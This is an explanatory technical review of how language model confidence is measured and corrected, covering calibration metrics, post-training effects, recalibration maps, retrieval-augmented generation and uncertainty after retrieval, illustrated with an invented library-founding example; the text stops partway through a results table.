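# Correcting Language Model Confidence with Retrieval, Consistency Checks and Fact-Checking

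## Raw model confidence and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model answers questions and writes prose by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and on most subjects its output is fluent and usually right. When it is wrong, the incorrect date or made-up court case reads just like a real one. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning statements that the model presents as fact but that are false or that the relevant source does not support.

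People who rely on a language model's answers would like to know the probability that each one is true. Language models already compute a probability for every word they write, but these probabilities are a mediocre guide to truth, so researchers correct them with evidence from outside the single answer. Every such correction needs a starting number and a way to grade confidence against the facts, so that researchers can tell whether the corrected number is better.

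### From token probabilities to a score for an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Each token probability therefore depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$, with $p_j$ the probability of the $j$-th token,

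$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j .$$

This product is the plainest form of raw confidence, meaning any confidence score that uses only the token probabilities of one answer. It has an obvious fault. Every factor is below 1, so long answers score lower than short ones whatever they say. If each token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a forty-token answer 0.13, although no token in the longer answer is any more doubtful. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the length-normalised score:

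$$\tilde{P}(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

Both answers now score 0.95. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) also computes two other scores from the token probabilities. One is the lowest token probability in the answer, on the idea that a single uncertain token can make a fact wrong. The other is the average gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position.

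However, as *MARS* (2024) points out, the normalised score does not correspond to an actual probability distribution. The scores of all possible answers would not add up to 1. A normalised score of 0.95 is the typical probability of a token in the answer, so it is a mistake to read it as a 95% chance of anything.

Whether length normalisation helps depends on the task. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), the usual reference for the normalised score, compared uncertainty measures with and without normalisation in machine translation and speech recognition, testing how well they detected wrong outputs and inputs unlike the training data. Normalising improved the results across these tasks, with one exception. *TokUR* (2025) found the reverse for plain sequence likelihood on mathematics problems. The length of the reasoning alone identified wrong solutions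 nearly as well as proper confidence scores did, presumably because models tend to write more when they are struggling with a problem. Plain sequence likelihood falls as the text gets longer, so it partly reflects this pattern, and normalising removes that advantage. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends the raw product of probabilities for short answers and the normalised score for long ones, where the product becomes vanishingly small. That seems a sensible default, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that normalising can introduce its own length bias.

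### What the score measures

Even if the length problem were solved, the score would still be the likelihood of a wording. It is calculated from which text tends to follow a question like this one, without checking the answer against facts about the world. A mistake repeated in the training text therefore becomes the likely continuation. If the training text hardly mentions a subject, the likely continuation is whatever usually fills that kind of gap, such as a plausible year or a common surname.

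Accurate confidence estimates can flag a doubtful answer, but they do not supply the missing fact. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Kalai and Vempala about facts that appear only once in the training text. A model whose probabilities match that text must hallucinate on these facts at a minimum rate that depends on how common such facts are.

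The score also splits across paraphrases. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of asking for the capital of France, which a model might answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Say, with invented figures, that these three wordings have probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The model then puts 0.95 on Paris being the capital, yet the answer it happens to write may score only 0.20. The quantity one would want is the total over all wordings with the same meaning $m$:

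$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, y \text{ means } m} P(y \mid x)$$

No one can list every wording, so researchers estimate this sum from several sampled answers, which is also how semantic entropy works. The wording of the question also matters. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to paraphrases of the same question.

### False, or merely unsupported

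Counting errors requires deciding what counts as one, and the word "hallucination" covers both statements that are false and statements that go beyond a supplied source, whether or not they are true. If a model is asked to answer from a town history with a misprinted date and repeats the misprint, it has followed its source but said something false. A model asked to summarise a contract may add a correct remark about the law that appears nowhere in the contract, and a lawyer checking the summary would want the remark removed even though it is true.

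Studies often use both tests under one name, and the choice of test affects the results. For short questions, Chauhan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination when it disagrees with a reference answer. For longer texts, they ask the model for a paragraph of facts about a river or a mushroom, split it into claims, and check each claim against the Wikipedia article on that subject. Only 48% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about rivers passed this test. Some of the other 52% may be true, since a true claim also fails if the article leaves it out.

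Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are graded. Chauhan and colleagues use another language model to grade short answers, and two people who re-marked 400 of them agreed with it 98.8% and 96.2% of the time. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer as a string of characters. This rule takes little computation and is repeatable, but it would accept "It was 1911, not 1921" when the right year is 1921.

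### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c$ for the confidence attached to an answer and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Of all the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The standard measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of answers in each:

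$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

For example, a model gives 60 of its 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

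The ECE is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, so confidence differs from accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. All of the error here is overconfidence. Liu and colleagues repeat a judgment from earlier work that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have underrated them, and two bins would give an ECE of 0.18. A single bin for all 100 answers would give only 0.06, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would mostly cancel. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method ranks higher. Two ECE values are comparable only if the researchers used the same binning method and similar questions.

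Calibration is also not enough, because confidence scores need to rank right answers above wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. In the original example, 62 of the 100 answers are right, so a system that attached 0.62 to every answer would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

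The example has 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which makes 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 20 = 840 pairs, and 1,156 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (840 + 578) / 2,356, or 0.60, which is slightly better than chance (0.50).

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average of $(c - Y)^2$. It is sensitive to both failings, and lower scores are better. The example scores 0.254, which is worse than the 0.236 of the useless system that always reports 0.62, because the example's overconfidence raises its score more than its modest ranking ability lowers it.

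People who deploy these systems usually care about when the system should answer and when it should abstain. A common rule is to answer only when confidence reaches a set threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. With a threshold of 0.8, the example system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right, so its coverage is 60% and its selective accuracy is 70%. Answering everything gives 100% coverage and 62% accuracy. The threshold therefore raises accuracy by eight percentage points but withholds 40 answers, half of which were correct. A confidence score with better discrimination would withhold fewer correct answers for the same gain in accuracy.

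### What further training does to calibration

Pretraining fits a language model to a huge body of text, producing a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and judgments about which replies people prefer. Both stages affect the model's token probabilities, and post-training tends to make them less reliable as measures of confidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, but the ECE rose to 0.074 after post-training.

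In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale and separated two possible causes. They ran six openly available models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with a plain prompt, and the post-trained model with the chat format that users normally see. Like OpenAI, they scored the model's confidence in all four options of each question.

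| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
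| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added a further 0.027. Together, they raised the ECE less for the larger model in each family than for the smaller one. Even so, the best post-trained ECE in the table is worse than that of all but one of the base models.

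Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that came next. Suppose a model put 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning was right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability off that meaning would reduce the penalty, and the adjustment is simple enough that a model should learn it over a long training run. Training that rewards preferred replies does not push the model to make this correction. They prove the link between calibration and whether such an adjustment could still reduce the penalty, and support the remaining steps with partial proofs and experiments.

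Their more than 650 experiments on open-ended questions mostly fit. Base models that answered directly, even small ones, were well calibrated over meanings. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version tuned only on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training did not. The effect of tuning on example conversations alone is less settled, because *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds overconfidence after such tuning across different datasets, though it tests multiple-choice answers.

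Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. The theory predicts poor calibration here, because it requires the model to be able to predict its own answer before it starts writing, and step-by-step reasoning is meant for cases where it cannot. Many current models reason at length before answering, so good calibration in a base model gives users little reason to trust the confidence of these models.

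Benchmark design is another cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers optimise what benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks measure only accuracy, giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess.

### Recalibration maps and their limit

If a model is reliably overconfident, a recalibration map can correct its scores. The map is a function that takes a raw score and returns an estimated probability that the answer is right. It must be fitted on answers with known outcomes, separate from the answers used to test it.

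Temperature scaling is the simplest map. It divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that $T$ is chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out data, and that a classifier's accuracy does not change because its top choice stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared and, surprisingly, often the most effective.

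Temperature scaling has only one constant to adjust, so it cannot fit every pattern of error. In the worked example, treating each answer as a choice between right and wrong, a temperature of about 2.6 lowers 0.9 to the correct 0.70 but lowers 0.6 only to 0.54, when the correct figure is 0.50.

Isotonic regression can match both. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. It sorts the labelled answers by score, merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, and gives each merged group its observed accuracy. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a monotonic, piecewise-constant function, meaning that it rises in steps. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents the method as binning with bin boundaries set by the data. In the example, it maps 0.9 to 0.70 and 0.6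 to 0.50, and the ECE on those 100 answers falls to zero, though it would be higher on new answers. A function with many steps can fit noise in a small sample, so isotonic regression needs more labelled data than fitting a single temperature does.

Labels are often scarce. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids them by using a pretrained model's confidence as the target, which is reasonable because base models are well calibrated. With the small Gemma 3 12B as the pretrained model, the method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

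No map of this kind can improve the ranking. Both methods are monotone when applied to a single score: if one answer scores higher than another before the map, it cannot score lower afterwards. A wrong answer that outranked a right one will still outrank it or, on a flat step of the staircase, tie with it. Ties count as half in AUROC, so the figure can shift a little, but no right answer overtakes a wrong one. In the example, AUROC is 0.60 before and after. The system can offer the same choices of coverage and selective accuracy as before, under more honest labels. (Temperature scaling on the logits of a question with many options is a slight exception. The new top probability depends on all the logits, so two different questions can change places.)

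Chauhan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 27% correctly. Its length-normalised score had a poor ECE of 0.34 but a good AUROC of 0.83. A recalibration map could improve that score a lot, because the score usually ranks correct answers above incorrect ones and only its scale is wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54% of SimpleQA questions correctly, twice as many. Its length-normalised score had an ECE of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On all five short-answer test sets, its ECE was within 0.01 of its error rate, as would happen if the score were near 1 for almost every answer. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, 94% of its answers were right, so a score near 1 looked well calibrated. A calibration map fitted on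 HotpotQA would therefore leave the SimpleQA answers very overconfident. A map fitted on SimpleQA could do little more than assign about 0.54 to every answer, and improving on that requires information that the score does not contain.

### An invented example: the founding of a library

Suppose the public library in the fictional town of Harrow Vale opened in 1921, but a model says it was founded in 1911. The model writes the year as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.97 and "11" with probability 0.845. Its raw confidence in the wrong answer is the product of the two, 0.82.

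The mistake can't be detected from the 0.82 alone. The "19" is easy to predict because many town libraries date from the twentieth century, and the "11" may get its probability from other libraries in the training text. A recalibration map would lower the 0.82 if answers with that score are correct less than 82% of the time. But it would lower the score of a correct date with the same 0.82 by the same amount, and it would not change the answer from 1911.

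Retrieval finds documents about the library, such as a town history, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Repeated sampling asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers agree, so answers of 1911, 1921 and 1908 would lower confidence in each. Self-reflection has the model assess or revise its own answer, for example by stating a percentage or by judging the answer true or false. Fact-checking scores how well a given source supports each claim in the answer, such as the claim that the library opened in 1911.

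## Retrieving evidence before answering

A town history could reveal the model's mistake about the Harrow Vale library. Such documents are usually supplied through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a searchable copy of Wikipedia to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that answered from its training alone.

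### The retrieval pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every document into short passages and stores them in an index that it can search quickly. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into 100-word pieces, which produced 21 million passages. The length is a compromise. A short passage can lose context if the text is cut in the wrong place. For example, it might say "It opened in 1921" without mentioning that "it" is a library. A passage of several pages would keep the context, but it would also include a lot of irrelevant text and take up space in the model's input.

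When a question arrives, the system searches the index by keywords, by meaning or both. The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks passages by how well their words match the words of the question, so it can miss a passage that calls the library a "reading room". Embedding search can close that gap. A neural network turns each passage $z$ into a list of numbers $\mathbf{d}(z)$ and the question $x$ into another list $\mathbf{q}(x)$, and training brings the lists for a question and a useful passage close together. Lewis and colleagues multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and convert the totals into a probability for each passage:

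$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

Neither embedding search nor BM25 is better on every task. Lewis and colleagues got 44.0% correct answers on Natural Questions with embedding search and 31.8% with BM25. BM25 did slightly better at checking claims against Wikipedia, perhaps because those claims centre on named people and things. In *DRAGIN*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that BM25 did better than a newer embedding method on all three datasets where they compared the two. The results probably differ partly because Lewis and colleagues started from a search network that other researchers had already trained on Natural Questions.

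Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so one option is to ignore them and use only each passage's position in the two lists. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this method, reciprocal rank fusion. If search $i$ puts passage $d$ in position $r_i(d)$, the merged score is

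$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\epsilon + r_i(d)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant that softens the difference between neighbouring positions. Set it to 10, and suppose the passage from the town history comes second in both lists. A page about a different Harrow comes first by keywords but tenth by meaning. The town history scores 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.167 and the other page 1/11 + 1/20 = 0.141, so the passage that did well in both searches comes out on top. Mala and colleagues also tried adding synonyms to the question, but dropped the idea because it helped only marginally and sometimes brought in irrelevant passages.

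A reranker then processes the question together with each of the top passages and reorders the list. This takes more computation than comparing lists of numbers prepared in advance, so systems rerank only a few passages.

Finally, the program places the best passages in the model's input beside the question, and the model writes its answer token by token as before. Each token probability now depends on the passages too. Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer $y$ separately for each of the top $k$ passages and took a weighted sum:

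$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the town history has a weight of 0.7 and leads the model to give "1921" a probability of 0.9, while another passage has a weight of 0.3 and leads to a probability of 0.2. The combined probability is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69. Later designs usually join the passages into a single input instead. With either design, the model can still draw on its training. The 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

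That system searched once per question. Current models often work as agents that make plans, call tools and retrieve documents over many steps, as Lin and colleagues describe. In a web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the program adds text from those pages to the model's input. The model then either answers or uses what it found to write another query. Several rounds help when one part of a question depends on another. For example, to find out when the architect of the Harrow Vale library died, the system must first identify the architect.

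### Deciding when to search

The simplest policy is to search before answering every question, but searching takes time, costs money and can make answers worse. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested a GPT-3.5 model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The model answered 72.9% of questions correctly without retrieval and 68.6% after one search per question.

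Another policy is to choose how much to search based on the type of question. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) describes Adaptive RAG, in which a small classifier predicts whether a question needs no search, one search or several. This takes little compute, but the classifier uses only the question. For example, "When did the Harrow Vale library open?" looks easy, and nothing in its wording indicates that the model has little information about the town.

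Jiang and colleagues based the decision on the model's token probabilities instead. Their method, FLARE, has the model draft its next sentence $\hat{s}_t$ without new documents. If every token in the draft has at least a threshold probability $\theta$, the sentence stays. Otherwise the system searches, and the model writes the sentence again with the retrieved passages in its input:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \ge \theta \\ \text{a new sentence written with passages} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

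FLARE also builds the search query from the draft. A query that contains the mistake may find misleading pages, so FLARE either deletes the improbable tokens or turns them into a question. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia articles, the GPT-3.5 model answered 28.2% of questions correctly without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE.

In the library example, the tokens of the wrong year have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.845. A threshold of 0.9 would trigger a search, but one of 0.8 would not. Jiang and colleagues justified their rule with evidence that large models are well calibrated, so a low probability often means that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But post-training weakens that link, and FLARE cannot catch a mistake that the model makes with high confidence.

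Su and colleagues raised a different objection, which is that FLARE treats all tokens alike. A model may be torn between "the" and "a" without lacking any fact. Their own method, DRAGIN, gives each token $t_i$ a score with three factors and searches when any score passes a threshold:

$$S(t_i) = \mathcal{H}_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i, \qquad \mathcal{H}_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}_i$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens $v$. The factor $a_{\max}(i)$ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to token $i$, which roughly measures how much the following text depends on it. The factor $s_i$ is 0 for common function words and 1 for all others. After triggering retrieval, DRAGIN cuts the text off at that token, builds a query from the earlier words to which that token gave the most attention, and has the model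 continue with the new passages.

Su and colleagues compared the methods on 12 pairings of three chat models with four datasets. DRAGIN beat a single search in 10 of them. FLARE did worse than a single search in 11, and worse than no retrieval at all in nine. FLARE's largest drop was on HotpotQA with Vicuna 13B. That model scored 22.8% without retrieval, 25.4% with one search, 9.2% with FLARE and 28.8% with DRAGIN. How much of this reflects FLARE itself is unclear, because Su and colleagues built their own version and ran it on much weaker models than Jiang and colleagues had used. Still, the results suggest that a probability trigger that works on one model may fail on another. DRAGIN cannot be used with some commercial services because it needs attention weights, which they do not reveal.

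Newer evidence gives little reason to prefer elaborate rules for deciding when to retrieve. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of 35 adaptive retrieval methods in which simple uncertainty measures often matched or beat complex pipelines. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested three recent models and found that the most accurate policy was to retrieve three times for every question. With GPT-OSS-120B on HotpotQA, this gave 89.3% correct answers. A rule that chose one to three rounds from the length and wording of the question gave 82.1% with 2.3 rounds on average, and rules based on the model's stated confidence were also less accurate than three fixed rounds. The test favoured repeated retrieval because Chhikara prepared the passages in advance and included supporting ones, whereas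 another round of live web search may find nothing useful. If the sources are good and cost matters little, selective rules are unlikely to do better than always searching.

Agents let the model decide when to search by writing a search request. Jiang and colleagues tried an early version of this by showing GPT-3.5 examples of such requests. This method scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for the probability rule. Developers have since trained models to request searches, and Self-RAG (2024) is an early example.

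### Grading the passages

A search almost always returns something, because some passage in the index is closest to the question even if none is any use. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed checking the passages before the model uses them. Their grader is a small language model, T5-large, which they trained to score how relevant a passage is to a question. It scores each of about ten passages between −1 and 1, and two thresholds then determine what the system does:

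- **Correct:** At least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, grades each strip and keeps the relevant ones.
- **Incorrect:** Every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** Anything in between. The system uses both the filtered passages and a web search.

Yan and colleagues added the Ambiguous action because, with only the other two, the results depended too heavily on the grader's accuracy.

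Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt Corrective RAG from free components and tested it on 1,385 PopQA questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. Corrective RAG answered 54.4% correctly and plain RAG 51.4%, a gain of about 42 questions in a single run. The grades were a useful signal of accuracy, since the system was right on 78.1% of the questions graded Correct but only 19.3% of those graded Ambiguous. Adding a Wikipedia search for the Ambiguous questions raised their accuracy only to 23.0% and did not improve accuracy over all questions.

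Yalavarthi also examined which words drove the grader's scores in nine cases. The scores depended mostly on whether names in the question also appeared in the passage. This works for people's names, but the grader gave a low score to a correct passage about who directed *Titanic*. By contrast, the grader usually marked passages for questions about someone's religion Correct, yet the system answered only 5% of those questions correctly, probably because the passages were about the right person but did not mention their religion.

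### When the passages do not contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguished passages that are relevant to a question from passages that answer it. They define a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. If the question is what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

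The definition does not require knowing the true answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a passage with a false date can count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, marking whether each context had enough information to answer the question, and tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, got 93% right. They then used it to label standard test sets and found that contexts often lacked necessary information. On MuSiQue, where questions combine two to four facts, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of questions.

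They also recorded how five models from 2024 handled the 115 hand-labelled cases. The context was sufficient in 63 and insufficient in 52, so one question changes a group's percentage by nearly two points.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
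| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, every model abstained at least half the time, but three of the five still gave a wrong answer in more than a third of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate changed the most, from 3.2% with sufficient passages to 36.5% without them.

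Supplying documents also made models abstain less often. In another comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval but on 18.6% with it. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer.

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the larger test sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from training, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some relied on a fragment in the passages that supplied the one missing fact. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own answer, and had the system abstain when the combined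 score was low. The share of the system's answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%, but the method did not help Gemma on MuSiQue.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. On MuSiQue, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%.

### How retrieval fails

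Retrieval can go wrong in several ways, and each leaves different signs.

| Failure | Library example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant found | The index holds no document about Harrow Vale | Every passage has a low relevance score |
| Plausible distractor | A passage says the town's school library opened in 1908 | Relevance scores are high, but the passage does not answer the question |
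| Outdated or false source | An old guidebook prints 1912 | The answer matches the passage, and only another source reveals the error |
| Conflict with training | A passage gives 1921, but the model learned 1911 | The model answers differently with and without the passage |
| Correct passage misread | A passage says that building began in 1919 and the library opened in 1921, and the model answers 1919 | The passage contradicts the answer |

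A relevance grader can usually detect the first failure but may miss a distractor. A grader that mainly matches names would probably accept the passage about the school library, since it mentions both "Harrow Vale" and "library". A sufficiency check tests whether the passage gives the public library's opening date, so it is more likely to reject this one.

Outdated and false sources are harder to detect because the passage is relevant, it appears to answer the question, and the model reports it faithfully. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders. Replacing the index updated the answers without retraining, but a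 system with an outdated index would consistently give outdated answers.

Conflicts between retrieved passages and the model's training are easy to detect by asking the question with and without the passages, but it is much harder to tell which answer is right. The passages may correct an error from training or introduce a new one. Mala and colleagues note that RAG systems still struggle in such cases and are prone to making statements that their passages do not support.

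Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when given a correct and sufficient passage, with error rates of 3% to 25% in Joren and colleagues' tests. Some apparent errors in such studies occur because the source disagrees with the reference answer. Others are real mistakes, in which the model fails to combine facts or gets the arithmetic wrong. Newer models have the same difficulty. In Chhikara's tests, the best of the three models answered only 61.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly after three rounds of retrieval, even though the passages supplied included supporting ones.

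For the Harrow Vale question, suppose the search returns one useful passage, from the town history, which says that the public library opened in 1921. The passage is relevant and sufficient, and it contradicts the model's answer of 1911, which had a raw confidence of 0.82. The town history could contain a misprint, so one passage does not settle the date, but it is the first evidence in the case from outside the model.

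## Re-estimating confidence after retrieval

With the town history in its input, the model answers that the Harrow Vale library opened in 1921. Its raw confidence, computed from the new token probabilities, might be 0.96, up from 0.82 for the old answer. But a passage about the town's school library might lead the same model to wrongly answer 1908 with a confidence of 0.94. Confidence after retrieval therefore needs to be tested separately, because it can rise when accuracy does not.

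### Why documents can raise confidence without raising accuracy

If a retrieved passage contains a single date, the model assigns that date a high probability, even if it is wrong or refers to a different building. The probability then mostly reflects how clearly the passage points to an answer.

Sampling several answers does not solve this problem, because answers that draw on the same passage will mostly agree even if the passage is wrong. It is less obvious why an irrelevant passage should raise confidence, but some experimental evidence supports Joren and colleagues' suggestion that any context may do so.

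### Seven uncertainty measures, with and without documents

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) ran the most detailed test, in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. They tested Llama 2 Chat 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA (facts about often obscure subjects). For each question, they sampled ten answers and computed seven measures of uncertainty. Lower values mean the model is more certain.

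The simplest measure is predictive entropy. For $B$ sampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_B$ to an input $x$, it is the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

$$\text{PE}(x) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln P(r_b \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Two more measures modify these to give extra weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. The other three use only the text of the answers. One roughly counts the distinct meanings among them, another measures their average similarity, and the last measures how far they spread around a central point.

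Soudani and colleagues computed all seven with no document, with a random document, with documents from ordinary search methods, and with a document known to contain the answer. The table gives the average predictive entropy.

| Model and questions | No document | Irrelevant document | Found by BM25 | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
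| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
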